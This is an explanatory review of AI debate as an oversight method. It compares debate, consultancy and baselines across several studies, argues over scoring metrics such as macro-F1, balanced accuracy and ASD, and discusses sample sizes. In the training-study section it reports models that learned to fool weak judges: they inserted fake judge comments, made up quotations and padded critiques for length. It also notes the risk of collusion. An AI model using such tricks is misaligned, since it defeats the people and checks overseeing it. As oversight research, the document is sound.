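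Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. In each successful pairing, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. The June revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 87.5 percent when the critic was right and 46.6 percent when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems, so some of this drop would have happened anyway. Still, the researchers conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better judgement, which the judge largely accepts. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that successful judges nearly always did some checking of their own, unless much of that checking followed the critic's lead.

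A judge who copies a good critic will score well as long as the critic is honest. The May experiments can't show what would happen if a capable critic deliberately argued for the wrong verdict.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge and its instructions. On the coding problems with Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic, debate led consultancy by 14.0 points when the prompt told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer and look for a counterexample. A simpler prompt reduced the lead to 7.3 points, and using the larger Qwen3.5-122B as judge with the original prompt reduced it to 3.3. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The lead shrank because consultancy improved, while debate scored about the same each time. The sceptical prompt had made the smaller judge reject too many correct programs when it saw only the proposer's argument.

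### What could explain the reversal?

The researchers changed several things between February and May.

| | February | May | Could it explain the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers | One or two | One | Only in part |
| Models | GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, with weaker judges | Included much stronger proposers, critics and judges | Probably a large part |
| Coding tasks | BigCodeBench+ | CodeContests+ | Probably, on coding |
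| Logic puzzles | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 | Unclear |
| Main score | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | No |

Dropping the second proposer removed the format in which debate had done worst. But in February, debate with one proposer and a critic also lost five of its eight comparisons, tied two and won one, so the change of format can't be the whole explanation.

The switch to macro-F1 can't explain the reversal either, because accuracy also rose significantly, by 8 to 11 points, in the three successful pairings. Whether macro-F1 is a fair measure is a separate dispute.

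Better models seem the most likely explanation. Debate didn't help the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, in either study, and the judges that benefited in May were all more capable. This fits the requirement that a judge be able to check a critic's claims, though Qwen3-4B had a different partner and different problems in the second study.

Better coding tasks probably contributed too. When a task has faulty tests, a critic can use them to attack a good program, and a judge can be marked wrong for accepting a program that does what the instructions ask. CodeContests+ gave the researchers more reliable labels. They also dropped the original ARC-AGI because their newer models had nearly mastered it, leaving too few wrong answers for a critic to catch.

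No experiment has tested February's models on May's problems, or May's models on February's. Such an experiment would show how much of the change came from the models and how much from the tasks.

### The June update on mathematics

In June, the researchers added olympiad-style mathematics problems from three collections. The table again shows macro-F1.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
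|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

*When does debate help a weak judge?* counts the first two rows as successes, for a total of five successes in eight combinations of task and models. Debate had no reliable effect in the other three.

Debate's advantage in mathematics looks smaller when the baseline is a judge who sees only the answer. With the larger Qwen models, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but beat the answer-only baseline by only 4.9, so most of its lead over consultancy arose because consultancy made the judge worse. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points and was practically level with the answer-only baseline. With Qwen3-4B as judge, debate scored 5 points below that baseline. The researchers read transcripts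 and found that proposers who spoke unopposed often persuaded judges to accept wrong answers.

The February finding about answers alone still holds in some settings. Across the eight combinations in the May and June results, debate clearly beat the answer alone in four, came within about a point of it in three and did worse than it in one.

Mathematics problems graded only on the final answer are also a poor fit for debate, because a critic can find a genuine error in the reasoning even when the answer is correct. If the judge rejects the solution because of that error, the study counts the verdict as wrong. In May, the researchers said they avoided such problems because models often reached the right number through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They suggested grading each step against a rubric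 instead, but the June results still use final answers.

### Is a critic who may agree still an adversary?

Julian Michael objected that this was not adversarial debate. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, he wrote that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model given extra prompts and helpers to help it grade better. He argued that scalable oversight needs tests in which the experts work against each other, because otherwise researchers are only comparing ways to organise cooperative models.

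The researchers accepted that their debates were collaborative. They modelled the design on the open debates in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, where the opponent always had to take the other side. At Zachary Kenton's suggestion, they instead let the critic choose its side, which they considered the fairest comparison with a consultant that also chooses its own answer. A critic that must always disagree has to invent faults when the solution is right.

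They also described how the format could become a training game. The proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagreed. When they agreed, neither would gain reward, and both would lose some if they were wrong. The researchers plan to test both this game and a fully adversarial one.

The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer is meant to stop the two models from colluding. But in training without an answer key, the judge would have to notice that both models were wrong, and judges did this very badly after debate on the February coding tasks. A critic might also learn to disagree whenever the judge seemed easy to persuade.

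The May results are good evidence that an independent check by a strong model can help a weaker model mark answers but, given Michael's objection, they don't test whether honest arguments beat dishonest ones.

### Critics rewarded for winning

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic when a weaker judge rejected the solution. The judge gave eight separate verdicts, and if six accepted the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They trained the same model in both roles.

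The prompt for some critics told them to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when those with this prompt behaved just like those told to attack. Telling a critic that it may agree therefore has little effect once training rewards it more for disagreeing.

Opposition still improved the model's accuracy, which peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one on mathematics problems outside the training set. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it later fell because the model had learned to fool the judge. One trick was to add comments that appeared to come from the judge, which about 90 percent of solutions contained by the time training was 30 percent complete.

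The critics also learned to write longer and longer attacks in early experiments with no word limit, and they won almost every time because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. In one experiment, they also weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first. Critics then often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. With this weaker judge, letting the solution's author reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the author's accuracy, though it had made no difference with the normal judge.

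Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* found mixed evidence on whether the critic needs training at all. The researchers imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate many solutions, critiques and replies, and favouring the ones that a weak judge scored highest. The 28 problems covered coding, ARC-AGI puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. The researchers measured whether the chosen solutions were correct, which is closer to the purpose of training than judge accuracy is.

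Choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the coding problems, but adding a critic reversed this effect. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on the coding problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference on average, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs. With a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer, results were no better than with no critic, whether or not they allowed draws. The findings may differ because the studies optimized the proposer to different degrees. Arcadia Alignment chose among at most 20 solutions per problem, while full training gives a model many more chances to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also used too few problems to rule out a small benefit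 from a stronger critic.

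## How should results be scored and reported so that they do not hang on one choice?

On the mathematics problems that the free-form researchers added in June 2026, debate with the larger Qwen models led consultancy by 15.5 points on one score, 6.3 on another and 2.5 on a third. Only the scoring formula differed between these three results. Readers need to know what each score rewards and how much of a reported lead could be chance.

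### Judges who accept too much

If a proposer is usually right, a judge can get a respectable accuracy score by always agreeing. Suppose the proposer is right on 608 of 1,000 solutions and the judge accepts all 1,000. The judge wrongly accepts 392 solutions but still has an accuracy of 60.8 percent.

Macro-F1 is much lower because it averages one score for correct solutions and another for wrong ones. Each of these F1 scores is

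F1 = 2 × right verdicts / (2 × right verdicts + wrong acceptances + wrong rejections),

where "right verdicts" means correct acceptances in the first score and correct rejections in the second. This judge gets

- correct solutions: 1,216 / (1,216 + 392) = 0.756
- wrong solutions: 0 / (0 + 392) = 0
- macro-F1: (0.756 + 0) / 2 = 0.378.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate scored lower than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, using accuracy as their main measure. By May, Elasky and colleagues had switched to macro-F1 because the share of correct solutions varied between tasks and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree. They later defended the switch with the 60.8 percent example, which they described as what happened when Opus 4.5 judged a consultant. That description can't be quite right, because the judge must have rejected some wrong solutions to get the macro-F1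 of 0.615 that they published.

Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. He imagined two judges who guess at random on questions where half the answers are correct. One accepts half of the answers and the other accepts 90 percent. The first gets a macro-F1 of 0.5. He put the second judge's score at 0.18, but the formula gives about 0.41, so the bias is smaller than he suggested. The bias also appears in the 60.8 percent example. If that judge tossed a coin instead of accepting everything, macro-F1 would rise from 0.378 to 0.494 while accuracy fell to 50 percent.

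The researchers replied by calculating how much of debate's lead this bias could explain. On the coding problems with the larger Qwen models, the proposer was right 73.7 percent of the time. The judge accepted 79.0 percent of solutions after debate and 86.4 percent after consultancy. Judges who accepted solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so by this estimate the bias could explain about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead.

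They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of correct solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted.

J is zero for any judge who accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it gives the same information on a more familiar scale. The table shows debate's lead over consultancy, in points, on all three scores.

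| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
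| Code | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Michael's objection doesn't change which judges benefited, because the first five leads are statistically significant on both accuracy and balanced accuracy, and the last three are not. It does matter for the size of the benefit, since with Qwen3.5-35B on mathematics, the lead in macro-F1 is more than twice the lead in balanced accuracy.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose between model judges. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76 percent of these and clears 85 percent of the rest, while Judge B catches 57 percent and clears 92 percent. Judge B scores higher on accuracy and macro-F1 because violations are rare, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, which averages the two rates, by 81 to 75 percent. In 100,000 simulated choices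 among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for macro-F1 and 67.5 percent for accuracy.

Balanced accuracy also works for the older consultancy studies, where the consultant is right in half the sessions. Ordinary accuracy in those studies is already the average of the judge's accuracy with truthful and untruthful consultants, so the two scores are equal. The choice between them starts to matter when models pick or write their own answers. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, so readers who care more about wrong acceptances need to see the two rates separately.

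### How much better does a truthful expert do?

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose scoring the expert's incentive instead of the judge's verdicts. Their agent score difference (ASD) compares what an expert would earn by arguing for the true answer with what the same expert would earn by arguing for the false one:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥.

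Here p⊤ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing an expert argue for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing an expert argue for that one. The two need not add up to 1 because they come from separate sessions. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful expert with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The ASD is log(0.8/0.6), which the paper gives as about 0.29, using natural logarithms.

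Their main argument against scoring by judge accuracy uses a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, so OpenTrust would have had over 90 percent accuracy with no oversight. Its ASD is zero, because the judge believes the model equally whether it defends the correct answer or a wrong one.

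ASD also makes direct answering a fairer baseline. Under direct answering, the expert's reward is the judge's existing belief in whichever answer the expert picks, so ASD measures how far the judge's beliefs already favour the truth. In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we call the expert, so p⊥ = 1 − p⊤ and ASD carries the same information as the judge's score.

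The logarithm goes to infinity when a probability reaches zero, so for their experiments the researchers used a version based on the Brier score. Written out, it simplifies to

ASD = 2(p⊤ − p⊥).

The Brier-based score is twice Youden's J, with the judge's probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. The Brier-based and logarithmic scores can rank protocols differently. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 give a higher logarithmic score than 0.8 and 0.6 (0.69 against 0.29) but a lower Brier-based score (0.2 against 0.4), so a study should specify which one it uses.

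Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
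| One argument for one answer, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but only slightly above direct answering. By the simplified formula, the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81 percent when answering directly and 84 to 86 percent after debate. The experiment used only 100 questions and one judge, and the researchers call it demonstrative.

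Consultancy's very low score is more surprising, because consultancy differs from the one-argument protocol mainly in letting the judge ask questions. The researchers conclude that questioning the expert made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also told the consultant that its sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct, while they gave the one-argument expert the debaters' prompt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the prompt.

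The same framework can predict an honesty rate instead of assuming one. If experts choose answers in proportion to the exponential of their reward, an expert facing the 0.8 and 0.6 in the paper's example would argue for the truth 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent, of the time. A stronger response to reward would push this towards 100 percent. All of this assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to lie. Because ASD is an average, it can look good even if a few questions strongly reward lying, so the researchers suggest reporting the worst cases as well.

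### Right but overconfident

Scoring judges on the probabilities they give can lead to the opposite conclusion from scoring them on accuracy. Under Michael and colleagues' logarithmic rule (base 2, minus 0.05 for each extra round), a judge who said 50 percent and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges did better than that in debates between people, averaging −0.89, but worse with human consultants (−1.24) and in GPT-4's debates (−1.20), even though they were right in 78 percent of GPT-4's debates.

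The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of this, since it averaged about 0.14 for judges of GPT-4's debates. The rest comes from confident mistakes. A judge who is right 78 percent of the time scores about −0.76 if they always claim 78 percent confidence, but about −1.47 if they always claim 99 percent.

Reported confidence is useful when a supervisor can set doubtful cases aside. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, discarding human verdicts with less than 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy on those to 94 percent.

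### How many sessions are enough?

A comparison between two formats also needs enough sessions to tell a real difference from luck. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference (p < 0.05) if the true difference is as large as they expect. For independent sessions, the number needed in each format is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

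where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For 84 percent in debate and 74 percent in consultancy,

n = 7.85 × (0.1344 + 0.1924) / 0.01 ≈ 257.

The 2023 study had 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. If the true rates of correct verdicts were 84 percent in debate and 74 percent in consultancy, a study of that size had about a 46 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The published percentages and p-value fit 130 correct verdicts in the debates and 71 in the consultancies. With one fewer correct verdict in the debates, p would have risen from 0.04 to 0.06.

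The result may still be real, especially as later studies found a similar gap. But a study this small reaches significance only if the measured gap is about 10 points or more. If the true gap were 5 points, any significant result would be at least double that.

Smaller differences need far more data.

| Comparison | Accuracy rates | Sessions needed per format |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and consultancy, model judge, 2024 | 76% and 54% | 70 |
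| Debate and consultancy, human experts, 2023 | 84% and 74% | 257 |
| Debate and double consultancy, trained models, 2024 | 77% and 75% | about 7,150 |

These figures assume that every session is independent, which is rarely true. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they drew several questions from the same story and held several debates on some questions. If each question has m sessions whose outcomes have correlation ρ, then n sessions give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Khan and colleagues' 953 human judgments covered 47 questions in four formats, or about five judgments per question in each format. With a correlation of 0.2, the roughly 240 judgments in each format would give about as much information as 130 independent ones.

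Using the same questions in every format helps, because hard questions then lower all the scores together. Elasky and colleagues also kept the proposer's solution the same in every format. To estimate the uncertainty in debate's lead, they recalculated it 10,000 times, each time on a new set of questions drawn at random from the originals with repeats allowed, and took the range that contained the middle 95 percent of the results. On 976 coding problems, debate led by 14.0 points with the larger Qwen models, with a range of 10.5 to 17.8. On about 120 logic puzzles, debate's lead with Gemini was also 14.0 points, but the range was 6.1 to 22.7.

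They also calculated that, in the two pairings where debate seemed to have no effect, they had 80 percent power to detect only leads of at least about 3.3 and 4.6 points, so they describe the result as no lead larger than 3 to 5 points. Their paper makes about 30 comparisons, so we would expect one or two to reach p < 0.05 even if none of the differences were real. The three main leads remain significant after a correction for the five main comparisons.

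### Choices that made little difference

Some design choices seem to matter less than the baseline or the honesty rate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues varied several of these choices on nine tasks, and Khan and colleagues did so on QuALITY.

| Choice | Nine tasks | QuALITY only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | No significant difference between one and three | GPT-4-Turbo as judge stayed accurate up to six; GPT-3.5 got worse after two |
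| Simultaneous or sequential turns | No significant difference | All debates simultaneous |
| Questions from the judge during debate | None allowed | No difference for people; model judges did worse |
| Drafts of each speech | Little difference between one and four | More drafts made debaters more persuasive and judges more accurate |
| Example debates shown to the judge | No significant gain from six | A few examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points |
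| Order of the two answers | No difference in average accuracy between one random order and both orders | Strong bias in some judges, so they read every debate in both orders |

Kenton and colleagues found no sign that sequential turns gave the second speaker an advantage, even though nobody answers the final speech. Sudhir and colleagues tested debates of two and four turns with both kinds of turn-taking, and all four versions scored almost the same. They point out that the theory behind debate predicts a benefit from extra turns only on harder problems than these.

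The number of rounds matters more for consultancy than for debate. Extra rounds raise consultancy's accuracy, which shrinks debate's lead. In Khan and colleagues' sessions, judges became less persuaded by consultants as the rounds went on. This raised accuracy because judges rejected more false answers, even though they also rejected more true ones. If the consultant were nearly always right, the same change could lower accuracy.

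According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used only one order. A judge who preferred the first answer would then have looked too accurate, which explains the disagreement about answer order. Judging each debate in both orders fixes this but doubles the number of judgments. Randomizing which answer comes first needs only one judgment per debate and removes the same error from the average.

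"No significant difference" also does not rule out small effects. On a single task with 128 questions and accuracy around 75 percent, two formats would have to differ by about 15 points for a test to have 80 percent power, assuming independent samples. Pooling tasks and reusing questions reduces that figure, but a study could still miss a difference of 2 or 3 points. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues halved debate's lead on coding problems just by simplifying the judge's instructions, so any report of the results should include those instructions.

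### A results table for an imaginary study

Suppose researchers test debate on 400 two-option questions about stories that the judge can't see. They run every protocol on every question, once with software checking the experts' quotes and once without. They include double consultancy because, as *Confirmation bias* notes, it was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. The numbers are invented and show judge accuracy in percent, and h is again the honesty rate.

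| Protocol | Quotes checked? | Truthful consultant | Untruthful consultant | h = 0.5 | h = 0.7 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes | – | – | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Double consultancy | Yes | – | – | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Consultancy | Yes | 90 | 44 | 67 | 76 | 85 |
| Debate | No | – | – | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Double consultancy | No | – | – | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Consultancy | No | 88 | 26 | 57 | 69 | 82 |
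| Direct answering | No quotes | – | – | 52 | 52 | 52 |

With checked quotes, debate scores 28 points higher than direct answering and 3 points higher than double consultancy. It scores 13 points higher than consultancy when the consultant is right half the time, but 5 points lower when the consultant is right 90 percent of the time. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could make debate look excellent, modestly useful or harmful.

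Readers can use the two columns for truthful and untruthful consultants to work out consultancy accuracy at any other honesty rate. The columns also show that checking the quotes raised accuracy by 18 points with untruthful consultants but by only 2 with truthful ones. Checking raised debate accuracy by 12 points. It raised consultancy accuracy by 10 points when half the consultants were truthful, so debate's lead barely changed, from 11 points to 13. At an honesty rate of 0.9, consultancy gained less than 4 points, and debate's deficit shrank from about 14 points to 5.

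In a free-form study, the same two columns would show the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones, for both debate and consultancy. The researchers would also have to report the proposer's accuracy, which would replace the honesty rate.

Debate's 3-point lead over double consultancy still needs a margin of error. Suppose judges reached the right verdict only with debate on 36 questions and only with double consultancy on 24, while the two formats gave the same result on the other 340. The lead is 12 questions out of 400, with a 95 percent range from about −1 to 7 points. The researchers would need about 1,300 questions to have 80 percent power to detect a 3-point lead at the same rate of disagreement.
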